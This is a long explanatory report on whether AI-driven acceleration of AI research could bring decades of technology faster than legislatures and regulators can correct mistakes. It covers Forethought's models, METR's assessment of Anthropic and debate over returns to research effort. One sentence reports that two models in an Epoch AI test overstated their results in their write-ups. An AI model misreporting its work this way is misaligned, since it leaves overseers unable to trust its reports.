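# Whether an intelligence explosion would bring decades of change faster than institutions can respond

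## The argument and the terms it uses

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems improve AI so effectively that years of AI progress happen in months or less. Some people who take the idea seriously think that systems good enough at research to build their own successors could also do research on drugs, weapons and materials, so decades of new technology might arrive within a few years. Legislatures, regulators, courts and treaty negotiators would have to respond to that technology, and it is far from obvious that they could do so in time. Some researchers propose using AI to help them keep up.

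In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse imagine the century from 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. (Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI.) The first nonstop flight across the Pacific happens in late 1925 and the first Moon landing in mid-1929. The Second World War, including the atomic bomb, takes about seven months. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if those involved had had only 24 hours to decide, they would have taken a different and much riskier course.

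If everything had sped up equally, the same events would have happened in the replay, only faster. The trouble is that people do not think, argue or learn ten times faster when technology advances ten times faster, and many political institutions keep to fixed schedules. So MacAskill and Moorhouse offer a second version, in which the century's technology arrives at its actual pace but everyone is awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day.

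### The argument in four premises

Written out, the argument runs as follows.

1. AI will come to do most AI research, and AI will improve much faster as a result.
2. The added research effort will speed up technology in general about tenfold.
3. Technology arriving at that rate will raise consequential, hard-to-reverse decisions in rapid succession.
4. The institutions that make those decisions cannot speed up as much.

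On this argument, mistakes will pile up faster than anyone corrects them. The proposed answer is to speed up correction too by building decision tools, meaning AI systems that help people forecast, check claims, deliberate, negotiate or choose policies.

Research effort is the total thinking that goes into research, measured by the number of human researchers who would contribute the same amount. The "tenfold" in premise 2 is a compression factor, which is the number of years of technological progress, at the average rate of the past century, that occur in one calendar year. A century of progress in a decade is a factor of ten. The decisions in premise 3 concern what MacAskill and Moorhouse call grand challenges, which are developments whose handling strongly affects the value of present and future life. Their examples include new weapons of mass destruction, autocracies that run on AI, a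 race for resources in space, and digital beings that might deserve moral consideration.

In this report, an institution is any lasting body or procedure that a society uses to make and enforce decisions, such as a legislature, regulator, court, election or treaty. Error correction is the cycle of noticing that a policy is failing, finding out why, agreeing on a change, making it and watching the result. An institution's response time is the calendar time it needs to complete one cycle.

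Put the last two ideas together and the worry becomes a multiplication. The technological change that happens during one round of correction equals the compression factor times the response time. Suppose a regulator needs five years per round. At the ordinary pace, five years' worth of new technology arrives before it has fixed its mistake. At a factor of ten, fifty years' worth does. To get back to where it started, the regulator would have to finish a round in six months. (The five years are only an illustration.)

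The argument can fail in several places. AI research might speed up for a while and then run short of chips. Slow laboratory work and clinical trials might hold the rest of technology near its usual pace. Inventions might come quickly, but their diffusion, or spread into ordinary use, might take years, which would also delay many of the decisions they raise. Institutions might also act faster under pressure than their normal schedules suggest. MacAskill and Moorhouse claim that fast progress would bring problems of its own, largely because human decision-making would struggle to keep up. They do not argue that it would be worse than progress at the ordinary pace.

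### Feedback loops and superintelligence

The phrase "intelligence explosion" comes from the mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good concluded that "the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that man need ever make."

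That reasoning describes a loop but doesn't specify which part of AI improves each round. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes three possible loops, which differ a good deal in speed. In the software feedback loop, AI improves the algorithms, data and training methods behind the next AI, without needing more chips. In the chip technology loop, AI designs better chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more chips.

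| Feedback loop | Work that AI takes over | Main delay in each round | Forethought's odds that this loop alone gives accelerating progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Research and engineering at AI companies | About three months to train a new leading model, less for later refinements | About 50% |
| Chip technology | Research at firms such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML | Many months to fit new designs into factories and print a stock of chips | About 65% |
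| Chip production | Mining, transport, and building and running chip factories | Years to build new factories | About 80% |

Whether a loop accelerates depends on how much output a doubling of inputs produces. If doubling research effort more than doubles output, the next doubling has more to draw on and comes sooner. If it yields less, progress speeds up at first and then slows again. The odds in the table are Forethought's rough guesses, and they leave out regulation and conflict. The estimated odds rise to about 75% when the software and chip technology loops run together, and to about 90% when all three do.

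The feedback loop most likely to accelerate is therefore also the slowest to complete. An explosion that had to wait for new chip factories would give governments years of warning, while a software explosion might give them months. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord shows that growth can be faster than exponential without reaching infinity in a finite time. That happens only if the time taken by each cycle of the loop shrinks rapidly towards zero. As long as a cycle takes weeks, progress can be very fast and still leave some time between one generation of AI and the next.

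Superintelligence, the modern word for roughly what Good had in mind, is AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost all intellectual work. It can exceed them in quantity (billions of copies, each thinking many times faster than a person) or in quality (ideas that no person would have had), and writers on the subject usually expect both. The four premises do not strictly need superintelligence, because the speed-up of technology in premise 2 depends on research effort, and an enormous number of AI researchers about as good as human ones would add a great deal of it.

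### Piecemeal reform, and why it takes time

The fear of uncorrected mistakes rests on an older account of how societies learn. In the 1940s, the philosopher of science Karl Popper argued that political reform should proceed as science does, by trial and error. Under what he called piecemeal social engineering, a government changes one institution at a time to address a concrete ill, such as poverty or unemployment, and keeps adjusting the change in light of its effects. Popper wrote that the reformer proceeds step by step, "carefully comparing the results expected with the results achieved", in a passage quoted in Econlib's *fine tuning policy*.

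Popper contrasted this with utopian engineering, the attempt to redesign a whole society from a blueprint. He objected that such projects end in tyranny. He also objected, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains, that when a reform touches many institutions at once, nobody can tell which change caused which effect, so nobody learns anything reliable. Mistakes in small reforms also do less harm and are easier to correct. Popper's examples, in an extract on the web page *popper reality*, include blueprints for health, insurance and arbitration courts, where a failure does no very great damage and readjustment is not very difficult. He valued democracy on similar grounds, mainly because elections let people remove bad rulers without bloodshed.

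All of this works only if the world moves slowly enough for people to see the results of one change before they have to make the next. Conditions also have to stay fairly stable in the meantime, or people will learn little from the results, and any mistake has to be reversible.

A legislature might set up a retraining scheme for unemployed workers and review it three years later. At a compression factor of ten, the economy would by then have thirty years of new technology in it. If the scheme had failed, the legislature would struggle to tell whether the design was bad or the jobs it trained people for had vanished. It would have changed only one thing, as Popper advised, but so much else would have changed that it would be in much the same position as the utopian planner. The third condition looks weakest for the grand challenges, because a new kind of weapon is harder to take back once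 several armies have it than a bad insurance rule is to repeal.

Popper's account is incomplete even at ordinary rates of change. Cornelissen (2014), in *Politics between philosophy and polemics*, argues that the rationality Popper borrows from science covers the choice of means but cannot account for the choice of ends, which makes his distinction between piecemeal and utopian reform hard to maintain. Some of the grand challenges are disputes about ends. One is whether digital beings should have rights, which observing a policy's results would only partly settle. Faster error correction, if AI could supply it, would therefore help more with some of these decisions than with others.

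### From Aschenbrenner to the 2026 paper

The current version of the argument took shape over a little more than two years. In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a series of essays called *Situational Awareness*. The chapter *From AGI to Superintelligence* covers what might follow artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. Aschenbrenner argued that once AGI exists, its developers will set it to work on AI research, and that it could then compress a decade of progress in algorithms into a year or less. He estimated that a decade of such progress amounts to at least a 100,000-fold gain in efficiency.

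He estimated the workforce from the number of AI chips, which he expected to reach tens of millions in service by 2027. At 2024 prices, those would generate about a trillion tokens an hour (a token is a word or piece of a word). He assumed that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute, or 6,000 an hour, which makes the chips equal to some 200 million people. Reserving half the chips for experiments leaves 100 million automated researchers.

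Aschenbrenner expected a million times more researchers to bring only about ten times more progress, mainly because they would have to share a limited supply of chips for their experiments. The best objection he had heard came from a friend, James Bradbury, who pointed out that tens of thousands of academics already work on machine learning, yet teams of perhaps a thousand people inside AI companies produce most of the advances at the frontier. If progress depended mainly on research effort, the academics should be contributing far more, so perhaps they lack chips. Aschenbrenner replied that most academics had been working on other problems and did not know what the companies knew, and that automated researchers would waste far fewer experiments. The reply is reasonable, but it doesn't show that chips aren't the limit, and Aschenbrenner called them the most important bottleneck.

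He then predicted that the speed-up would spread to robotics and the rest of science, as if the technology of the twentieth century had arrived in under a decade. People would have "extremely scarce time to make the right decisions". These predictions outline premises 2 to 4, but he wrote only a few sentences about them, in a chapter mostly about algorithms and the power that superintelligence would confer.

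MacAskill and Moorhouse made this problem their main subject in March 2025. They argued that some grand challenges will arrive before there is any aligned superintelligence, meaning one that pursues the goals people intend, to solve them. They also argued that some solutions, such as agreements to share power, are feasible only if people work on them beforehand. They were responding to a common view that everything depends on alignment. On that view, humanity loses control for good if alignment fails, and aligned AI solves whatever problems are left if it succeeds. MacAskill and Moorhouse supported the factor of ten with a growth model, and listed AI tools for collective decision-making among the things to build now.

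*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), published on September 28, 2026, is the most prominent statement so far. It argues that a software-driven intelligence explosion is possible, that preliminary evidence supports it, and that governments should treat preparation as urgent. Its 22 authors include the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Barto. They also include OpenAI's chief scientist (Jakub Pachocki), Microsoft's chief scientific officer (Eric Horvitz) and a co-founder of Anthropic (Jack Clark) (Olson, 2026, *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*). Some of the authors therefore work for companies that are trying to automate AI research. They see evidence that outsiders don't, but their employers gain if investors believe the technology is this powerful.

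In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) estimated a more than 60% chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028.

The best-known number in the joint paper is that a year's worth of AI progress might come to take about five weeks. The calculation starts at the point where AI does all AI research. It depends on the returns to research effort, *r*, which is how many times the quality of AI software doubles when research effort doubles once. Progress speeds up if *r* is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. Chan and colleagues take estimates from three subfields of AI, with central values of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9. On the average of the underlying figures, each doubling of software quality takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine of them take about 17 months, and by then progress is more than ten times as fast as it is today, so a year's worth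 at today's pace takes about five weeks.

The result holds only if *r* stays at its current value and nothing else slows progress, such as a shortage of chips or data, or the months that a long training run takes. The estimates of *r* are also imprecise. In two of the three subfields, the 90% range extends below 1, where there would be no acceleration. The estimates also come from years when the supply of chips was growing quickly, so some of the apparent return to research effort may be a return to chips. The paper reports all of these limits and adds that the productivity gains from automation have not yet reached the level needed to start an explosion, though its authors think newer systems are getting close.

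Chan and colleagues ask governments for three things. The first is visibility, with companies reporting to governments and outside auditors how much of their AI research is automated and how fast their systems are improving. The second is a set of ways to slow or steer the process, including safety conditions for continued development, the ability to pause particular research workloads in data centres, and tools for verifying international agreements. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a one-page summary from GovAI, the research institute where Chan works, also proposes a "speed limit on capabilities growth". The third request is for governments to prepare by shortening their response times, both by safely using AI in policy work and by writing emergency plans in advance, since normal policymaking would be too slow once an explosion had begun.

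Chan and colleagues' 2026 paper concerns a tenfold rise in the pace of AI progress, whereas MacAskill and Moorhouse's 2025 paper concerns a tenfold rise in the pace of technology as a whole. Chan and colleagues think the first could well lead to the second, but they do not commit themselves to it. They write that even AI that surpasses humans across the board "may not significantly accelerate technological progress", because experiments take time, specialised materials need supply chains and regulators have to give approval. An AI company could be doubling the efficiency of its models every month while a vaccine trial still took as long as it does now. MacAskill and Moorhouse, meanwhile, expect a century of technology in a decade even if the software feedback loop never takes off. The 2026 paper is therefore evidence for premise 1 but bears much less on premise 2.

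## How much AI is speeding up AI research

Premise 1 is that AI will come to do most AI research and will then improve much faster. By late 2026 there was some evidence for both parts, most of it from a single company, Anthropic, which seems to be improving its models about twice as fast as it did a year or two earlier. Whether the pace keeps rising depends largely on whether the software feedback loop can sustain itself.

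### What keeps the loop going

Once an AI system can do the whole job of a human researcher, a company can run as many copies as its chips allow. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue that automated researchers would soon outnumber today's leading human researchers by orders of magnitude, and that progress would jump as a result. They then ask whether progress would keep speeding up if the supply of chips stayed fixed. That depends on whether the feedback loop, in which better AI does the research that improves AI further, can outweigh diminishing returns, since researchers pick the easy improvements first and each new one takes more work.

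The loop sustains itself if *r*, the number of times software performance doubles for each doubling of research effort, is at least 1. Suppose AI does all the research, and doubling the software's performance effectively doubles the research workforce. If *r* is 2, each doubling of performance takes about 1.4 times as much work as the one before, but the workforce has doubled, so it takes only about 0.7 times as long. If *r* is 0.5, each doubling takes four times as much work, so the doubled workforce needs twice as long.

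The table follows both cases, and the borderline one, from a first doubling that takes six months.

| Doubling of software performance | Months if *r* = 2 | Months if *r* = 1 | Months if *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Second | 4.2 | 6 | 12 |
| Third | 3 | 6 | 24 |
| Fourth | 2.1 | 6 | 48 |
| Fifth | 1.5 | 6 | 96 |
| All five together | about 17 | 30 | 186 |

Five doublings make the software 32 times as good. The accelerating loop gets there in under a year and a half, and the fizzling one in fifteen and a half years. Taken literally, *r* = 2 implies infinitely many doublings within 21 months, so something the model leaves out, such as training time, must eventually limit progress. If *r* is just under 1, progress could stay fast for years before anyone could be sure that it was fading. At 0.8, for example, each doubling takes only about a fifth longer than the last.

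### Why the condition may hold

Eth and Davidson estimate *r* from history by comparing how quickly AI software has improved with how quickly the research effort behind it has grown. For example, if software performance had doubled every six months while the number of researchers doubled every year, each doubling of research effort would have come with two doublings of performance.

Eth and Davidson measure software progress by how much less computing power a newer system needs to match an older one. OpenAI found that training an image recognition system to a given standard took 44 times less computing power in 2019 than in 2012, so efficiency doubled about every 16 months. In machine translation, it doubled every four to six months. For language models, the research group Epoch AI estimated that training efficiency doubled about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% range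 of five to 14 months. An informal analysis of the cost of running language models gave a doubling time of 3.6 months, though cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins explain part of that. Eth and Davidson give most weight to the language model estimates and settle on about six months. They judge that research effort has probably grown more slowly, which puts *r*, the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort, above 1.

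The estimate could be wrong in either direction. Measures of efficiency leave out tasks that older systems could not do at all, such as holding a useful conversation, so they probably understate how much software has improved. But this record also comes from years when the chip supply was growing fast, which may inflate *r*. Language models may also have improved unusually fast compared with other software. An analysis of algorithms of all kinds, which Eth and Davidson also cite, found that close to half of the classes had barely become more efficient over several decades. If AI moved to a very different basic method, its recent record might be a poor guide to later progress.

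Even if *r* is high enough, long training runs and a shortage of chips for experiments could still slow the loop. Eth and Davidson answer that better algorithms have made both experiments and training more efficient in the past, so both could take less time as the software improves. That seems plausible, but companies would have to use these gains to finish sooner, and they have often used them to train more capable models instead.

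### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The discussion so far concerns a future in which AI does all of the research. The best measurement of how much partial automation has already sped up research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5, 2026. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, and Anthropic gave it internal access.

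METR's study of Anthropic took eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29, and the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, according to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute (the computing power used to make a model), headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly for data analysis.

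METR tracked progress on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the figure falls to 1.4. METR thinks either Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Its overall judgment is "around twice", and it would not be surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

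The estimate depends heavily on which models are included in the trend. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, notes that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump, when Anthropic's Mythos model appeared, and no other change of pace. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), he explains that including unreleased models makes that reading much harder to defend and raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI improving AI.) More frequent releases can also make progress look faster when it isn't, a problem Epoch AI tries to avoid in its own tests for acceleration.

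METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If that is right, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one, compared with the actual 1.9 times. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks that factors other than AI probably helped in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

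Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up its competitors. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, so readers have to trust METR on the 80% figure and the absence of bottlenecks. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in more than one way.

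Its independence was good but imperfect. Bot Mutiny reports that one team member received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the work. It also reports that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how the company divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR disclosed that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. None of this clearly suggests that the figure is too high or too low.

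The exact number matters more to Anthropic than to METR, because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much, provided that automation is a plausible cause (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). In its public risk report in August, Anthropic described a large speed-up from AI that was still less than a doubling. In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher, according to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

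Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks that Anthropic has crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but goes only as far as calling it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The uncertainty range around the estimate is 1.3 to 3 and the rule takes effect at 2, so people can reasonably disagree about whether it applies.

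### Ten times the labour for twice the progress

If AI has nearly doubled the pace of AI progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more, because progress comes from both training compute and better software, and AI has sped up only the software. If compute and software used to contribute equally, software must improve three times as fast for total progress to double while compute grows at its old rate (1 + 3 is twice 1 + 1). Cotra estimates this factor at 2.5 to 3, then widens the range to 2 to 3 because it is uncertain how much progress has sped up and how much of the speed-up AI has caused.

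Better software takes experiments as well as thinking. In a simple economic model that gives the two equal weight, increasing only the thinking raises the pace of progress by the square root of the increase. Researchers would therefore have to get 4 to 9 times as much done to double or triple the pace. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI has to help more and more to maintain the new pace. Cotra's rough guess for the present is a factor of ten, as if every researcher at Anthropic had ten working days for each actual day.

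Anthropic's staff informally estimate that AI speeds up their work by a factor of about twelve. This is close to Cotra's number, but people are not very good at judging how long their work would have taken without help, and Cotra's calculation depends on a guess about how much experiments matter. The METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) based his estimate on code output instead. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Coding is only part of research, so this does not imply an eightfold increase in research. But if the code is as good and as concise as it used to be, every economic model Kwa tried implies that coding agents alone had more than doubled what a researcher gets done. Some of his METR colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

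AI is also doing more of the work with little help. Anthropic estimates that Claude, its AI, led 26% of the company's research and development in August 2026 under high-level human supervision. Chan and colleagues report that the figure was 1% five months earlier. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind that estimate, so the exact figure warrants some caution, but a rise that steep is probably real.

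The implications of the rise are less clear. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, objects to treating Anthropic's chart as a sign of an approaching explosion. The highest level of automation on it, which seems to mean full autonomy on a task, was still at zero. He also thinks that even if AI fully automated tasks, people would still have to do the work between them, which is essential but hard to specify. He cites software engineering as a precedent. AI writes nearly all the code at many companies, but they still need engineers. They ship software moderately faster, and it isn't clear that users are much better off.

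METR assessed how good the models were, not how much work had gone into them, which answers part of this. Extra output at Anthropic did somehow lead to better benchmark scores. But the ratio between Cotra's ten and METR's two fits Narayanan's general point well, because a large gain in what researchers could do became a much smaller gain in what they achieved.

### Can AI invent the methods?

AI can greatly speed up a company's research by writing code, running experiments and fixing what breaks. To take over the research altogether, it also has to come up with the ideas. Epoch AI tested this in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) by asking two models to invent a training method as good as a recent one that human researchers had devised and the models had not seen. Each model could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and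 Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but their results are hard to compare because they already knew of the human method.

The result comes from one task, and the two models that had not seen the answer were already behind the newest ones. Still, it fits what METR heard at Anthropic, where AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, though Bot Mutiny reports that researchers described "signs of life". So the doubling at Anthropic has happened with people still supplying much of the direction, which is the part of the job where replacing them would matter most.

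Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a widely followed podcast, argued in November 2026 that AI may take over this last part sooner than people expect, because AI research resembles the checkable work at which AI already excels. A computer can check whether a proof is right or a program passes its tests, so AI can learn from millions of automatically marked attempts. Much AI research can be checked in a similar way, since a researcher can change the training code, train a small model and see whether it scores better. Recent evidence has changed Patel's timeline considerably, and he now expects superintelligence by 2030, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Quickly, There's No Time*.

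The argument is strong for small experiments. It is weaker for questions that only a full-sized training run can settle, since nobody can afford millions of those runs, and for deciding which questions are worth the computing power. Epoch AI's task was about as easy to check as research gets, and the models still did badly at it. METR's figures for Anthropic also cover well-specified tasks, where Patel's argument implies the fastest gains, so they are less informative about work with no clear right answer.

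### The case that progress will get harder

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science-fiction writer who is usually optimistic about technology, thinks the feedback loop of AI speeding up AI research is far too weak to cause an intelligence explosion. He writes in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that, on the best current data, the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. He still expects very rapid progress compared with nearly any other technology.

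Naam argues that AI looks better on benchmarks than in real research, and that impressive gains in benchmark scores bring sharply diminishing returns. Keeping up the present pace takes exponentially more resources because the remaining ideas are harder to find, so better AI may be needed just to stop progress from slowing down. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also stress diminishing returns and rising costs in *Are we approaching an intelligence explosion?* (November 2026). Nathan Lambert, who builds and writes about language models, took a similar view in *Lossy self-improvement* (March 2026). Lambert expected a year or more of rapid progress at the leading companies, with real self-improvement but no fast takeoff.

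Cotra accepts much of the mechanism that Naam describes. In her estimate, the labour boost has to keep growing because ideas get harder to find. They disagree about the size of the effect by a factor of five or ten, which shows how little data anyone has. Eth and Davidson, working from the history of efficiency gains, think the loop is probably already strong enough to keep accelerating progress once AI does all the research. Naam thinks it is far too weak, but says that he could be wrong and that the field needs better data.

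One of Naam's supporting claims, that there was no sign of runaway acceleration, has held up badly. He made it in late September, and less than six weeks later METR reported that Anthropic's pace had about doubled. A doubling isn't a runaway, and the 1.4 figure for all developers is much smaller, but people who follow these numbers professionally had expected less. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, according to Mowshowitz.

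The blogger Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay, is agnostic about whether there will be an intelligence explosion. He expects AI to become strongly superhuman at most things either way, and in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) he suspects that this is the wrong debate to have. That may be true for someone who wants to know where AI ends up, but it matters a great deal to a legislature whether the same systems arrive in 2027 or in 2040.

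### What the researchers expect

Researchers were split well before the METR report. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 of them, conducted in August and September 2025, from universities and companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The interviewees broadly agreed that AI would grow from an assistant that writes code into a developer that works alone, but their predictions diverged after that point. Academics were more doubtful about explosive growth than people at the leading companies.

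The difference has at least two explanations. People in the companies see unreleased systems and internal data, and they also work in places where belief in the technology is close to a condition of the job. The interviews don't show how much each contributes. They also aren't a poll of the field. Of the 182 people invited, 25 were interviewed, and the interviewers found many of them by searching for terms like "recursive self-improvement" or through personal recommendations. People who dismiss the idea were less likely to be in the sample.

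Their forecast about secrecy is probably the more useful result. Seventeen of the 25 participants expected companies or governments to keep systems with advanced coding or research abilities increasingly for their own use. They reasoned that a company that sells access to its best automated researcher helps its rivals and gives up chips it could use for its own research. One participant guessed that $100,000 of computing power might replace $1 million of researchers' salaries. METR's work has since shown that the acceleration at Anthropic is much easier to miss without the unreleased models, so a government that watched only public releases would see it late.

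### From twofold to tenfold

A doubling of the pace would be expected both early in a self-sustaining explosion and in a loop that is about to fizzle out. Both begin with a jump, when AI first adds a lot of research effort, and they diverge only over the next few doublings. METR compared the average over one period with the average over an earlier one, which can show that the pace went up but is a poor way to tell whether it is still rising. Companies also kept adding chips throughout, so the measurement provides little direct evidence about *r*, which concerns how much software can improve itself when the chips stay the same.

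Cotra's calculation gives some idea of how far away a tenfold speedup is. If compute and software used to contribute equally to AI progress, and compute keeps growing at the same rate, software has to improve 19 times as fast for overall progress to go ten times as fast. Under the same square-root rule, researchers would have to do about 360 times as much work, compared with 9 times for a doubling of the pace. Allowing for ideas getting harder to find would raise both figures. The square-root rule also implies, fairly optimistically, that enough thinking can always make up for a shortage of experiments. If it can't, there is a limit to the pace that adding more automated researchers wouldn't raise.

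A factor of 360 is not absurd, though, compared with the millionfold increase in researchers that Aschenbrenner had in mind. Most of the increase might also come late. While people still have to choose the experiments and read the results, they slow down the rest of the work, and extra copies of the AI are mostly idle. If AI took over those last tasks, the effective workforce could rise very suddenly. On this view, the present doubling is a poor guide to later growth because it comes before the point where Chan and colleagues start their calculation.

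The clearest evidence of a self-sustaining loop would be a pace of research that keeps rising by more than new chips and staff can explain. In the conversation *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasters behind the scenario *AI 2027*, put it above 50%. They agreed that the gap was not huge, and that even Erdil's figure is high enough for the world to need a plan.

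## Whether more research would bring a century of technology in a decade

Even if AI becomes as good at research as people are, premise 2 holds only if the added research effort speeds up technological progress in general about tenfold. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate how fast research effort would grow, then use an economic growth model to work out how much technology the extra effort would produce.

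### How fast research effort would grow

The estimate starts from parity, when AI adds as much to research as doubling the number of human researchers would. Growth after that depends on three inputs. When Forethought published the paper in 2025, developers were training their largest models with about 4.5 times as much computing power each year as the year before. Better algorithms were cutting the computing power needed for a given performance to about a third each year. The computing power available to run finished models was growing about 2.5 times a year.

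Companies can use better training to make models smarter or to let them run on less computing power. For simplicity, MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that companies do only the second. The same chips could then run about ten times as many copies each year as the year before. With computing power also growing 2.5-fold a year, the number of AI researchers would grow 25-fold a year, a rise of 2,400%. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year, so they describe AI research effort as growing 600 times faster. The ratio is smaller when measured in doublings. AI research effort would double about every eleven weeks and human effort about every 18 years, a ratio of roughly 80.

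Such growth can't last. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the largest training runs to grow about another 10,000-fold before they reach limits such as the supply of power. They work out two cases for the decade after parity. In the conservative case, training runs have already stopped growing and there is no software feedback loop. In the aggressive case, training runs keep growing and the loop works.

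| Input | Yearly growth in early 2025 | Conservative case | Aggressive case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 4.5 times | None | 2 times |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3 times | 2.5 times | 5 times |
| Computing power for running models | 2.5 times | 2 times | 2.5 times |
| AI research effort | At least 25 times | 5 times | 25 times |
| AI research effort over ten years | | 10 million times | 100 trillion times |

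One passage in the paper puts the lower total at ten billion, but the calculations use ten million.

Newer data support MacAskill and Moorhouse's tenfold figure for the falling cost of running a model. They based it partly on one comparison: performance that cost $20 per million tokens in late 2022 cost about four cents by the time they wrote. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a study for Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the price of a given score across five benchmarks had fallen 13-fold a year. Part of that fall comes from cheaper chips. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that a dollar buys about 1.35 times as much computing each year, and dividing that out leaves a little under tenfold.

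It may not hold for a whole decade, though. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a newly reached level of performance falls about 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. The model follows one level of ability, that of a human researcher, for ten years, so the slower rate is probably the better guide. Even that is faster than the 2.5-fold rate in the conservative case. Prices also reflect what companies choose to charge, which may not match their computing costs.

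The estimate for chips also looks about right, or slightly low. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024 (You, *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*). Chips have also become better suited to running AI agents, and capacity for this work grew considerably faster than raw computing power (Li, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*).

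There may soon be enough chips to run more AI agents than there are human researchers. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates that two years of chip production could support tens to hundreds of millions of agents running on today's most capable models, while about ten million people do research worldwide. But matching the human research workforce also depends on how good the agents are, and the decade that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe has not started yet. In November 2026 Epoch AI tried six models on its own work, including the two strongest public ones, and none met its standard for an employee (*Our latest work*).

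### From effort to technology

To convert effort into progress, Forethought uses what economists call an idea production function:

rate of technological growth = *a* × *S*^λ × *A*^(−β)

*A* is the level of technology, measured by how much the economy produces from a given amount of labour and equipment. Its growth rate is the percentage by which *A* rises in a year. *S* is research effort, and *a* is a constant that sets the scale. The exponents λ (lambda) and β (beta) represent two kinds of diminishing returns.

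Two effects limit how much extra research effort speeds up technological progress. Economists call the first "stepping on toes". When more people do research at the same time, they duplicate more of each other's work, and λ measures how much of the extra effort still counts. At λ = 0.75, a hundred times as much effort makes progress only about 32 times as fast. The second is "fishing out", in which researchers use up the easy ideas, as also happens in AI research. β measures how much harder progress gets as technology advances. At β = 2.4, once the level of technology has doubled, the same effort produces only about a fifth as much growth. With λ still at 0.75, keeping up the old pace then takes about nine times as much effort.

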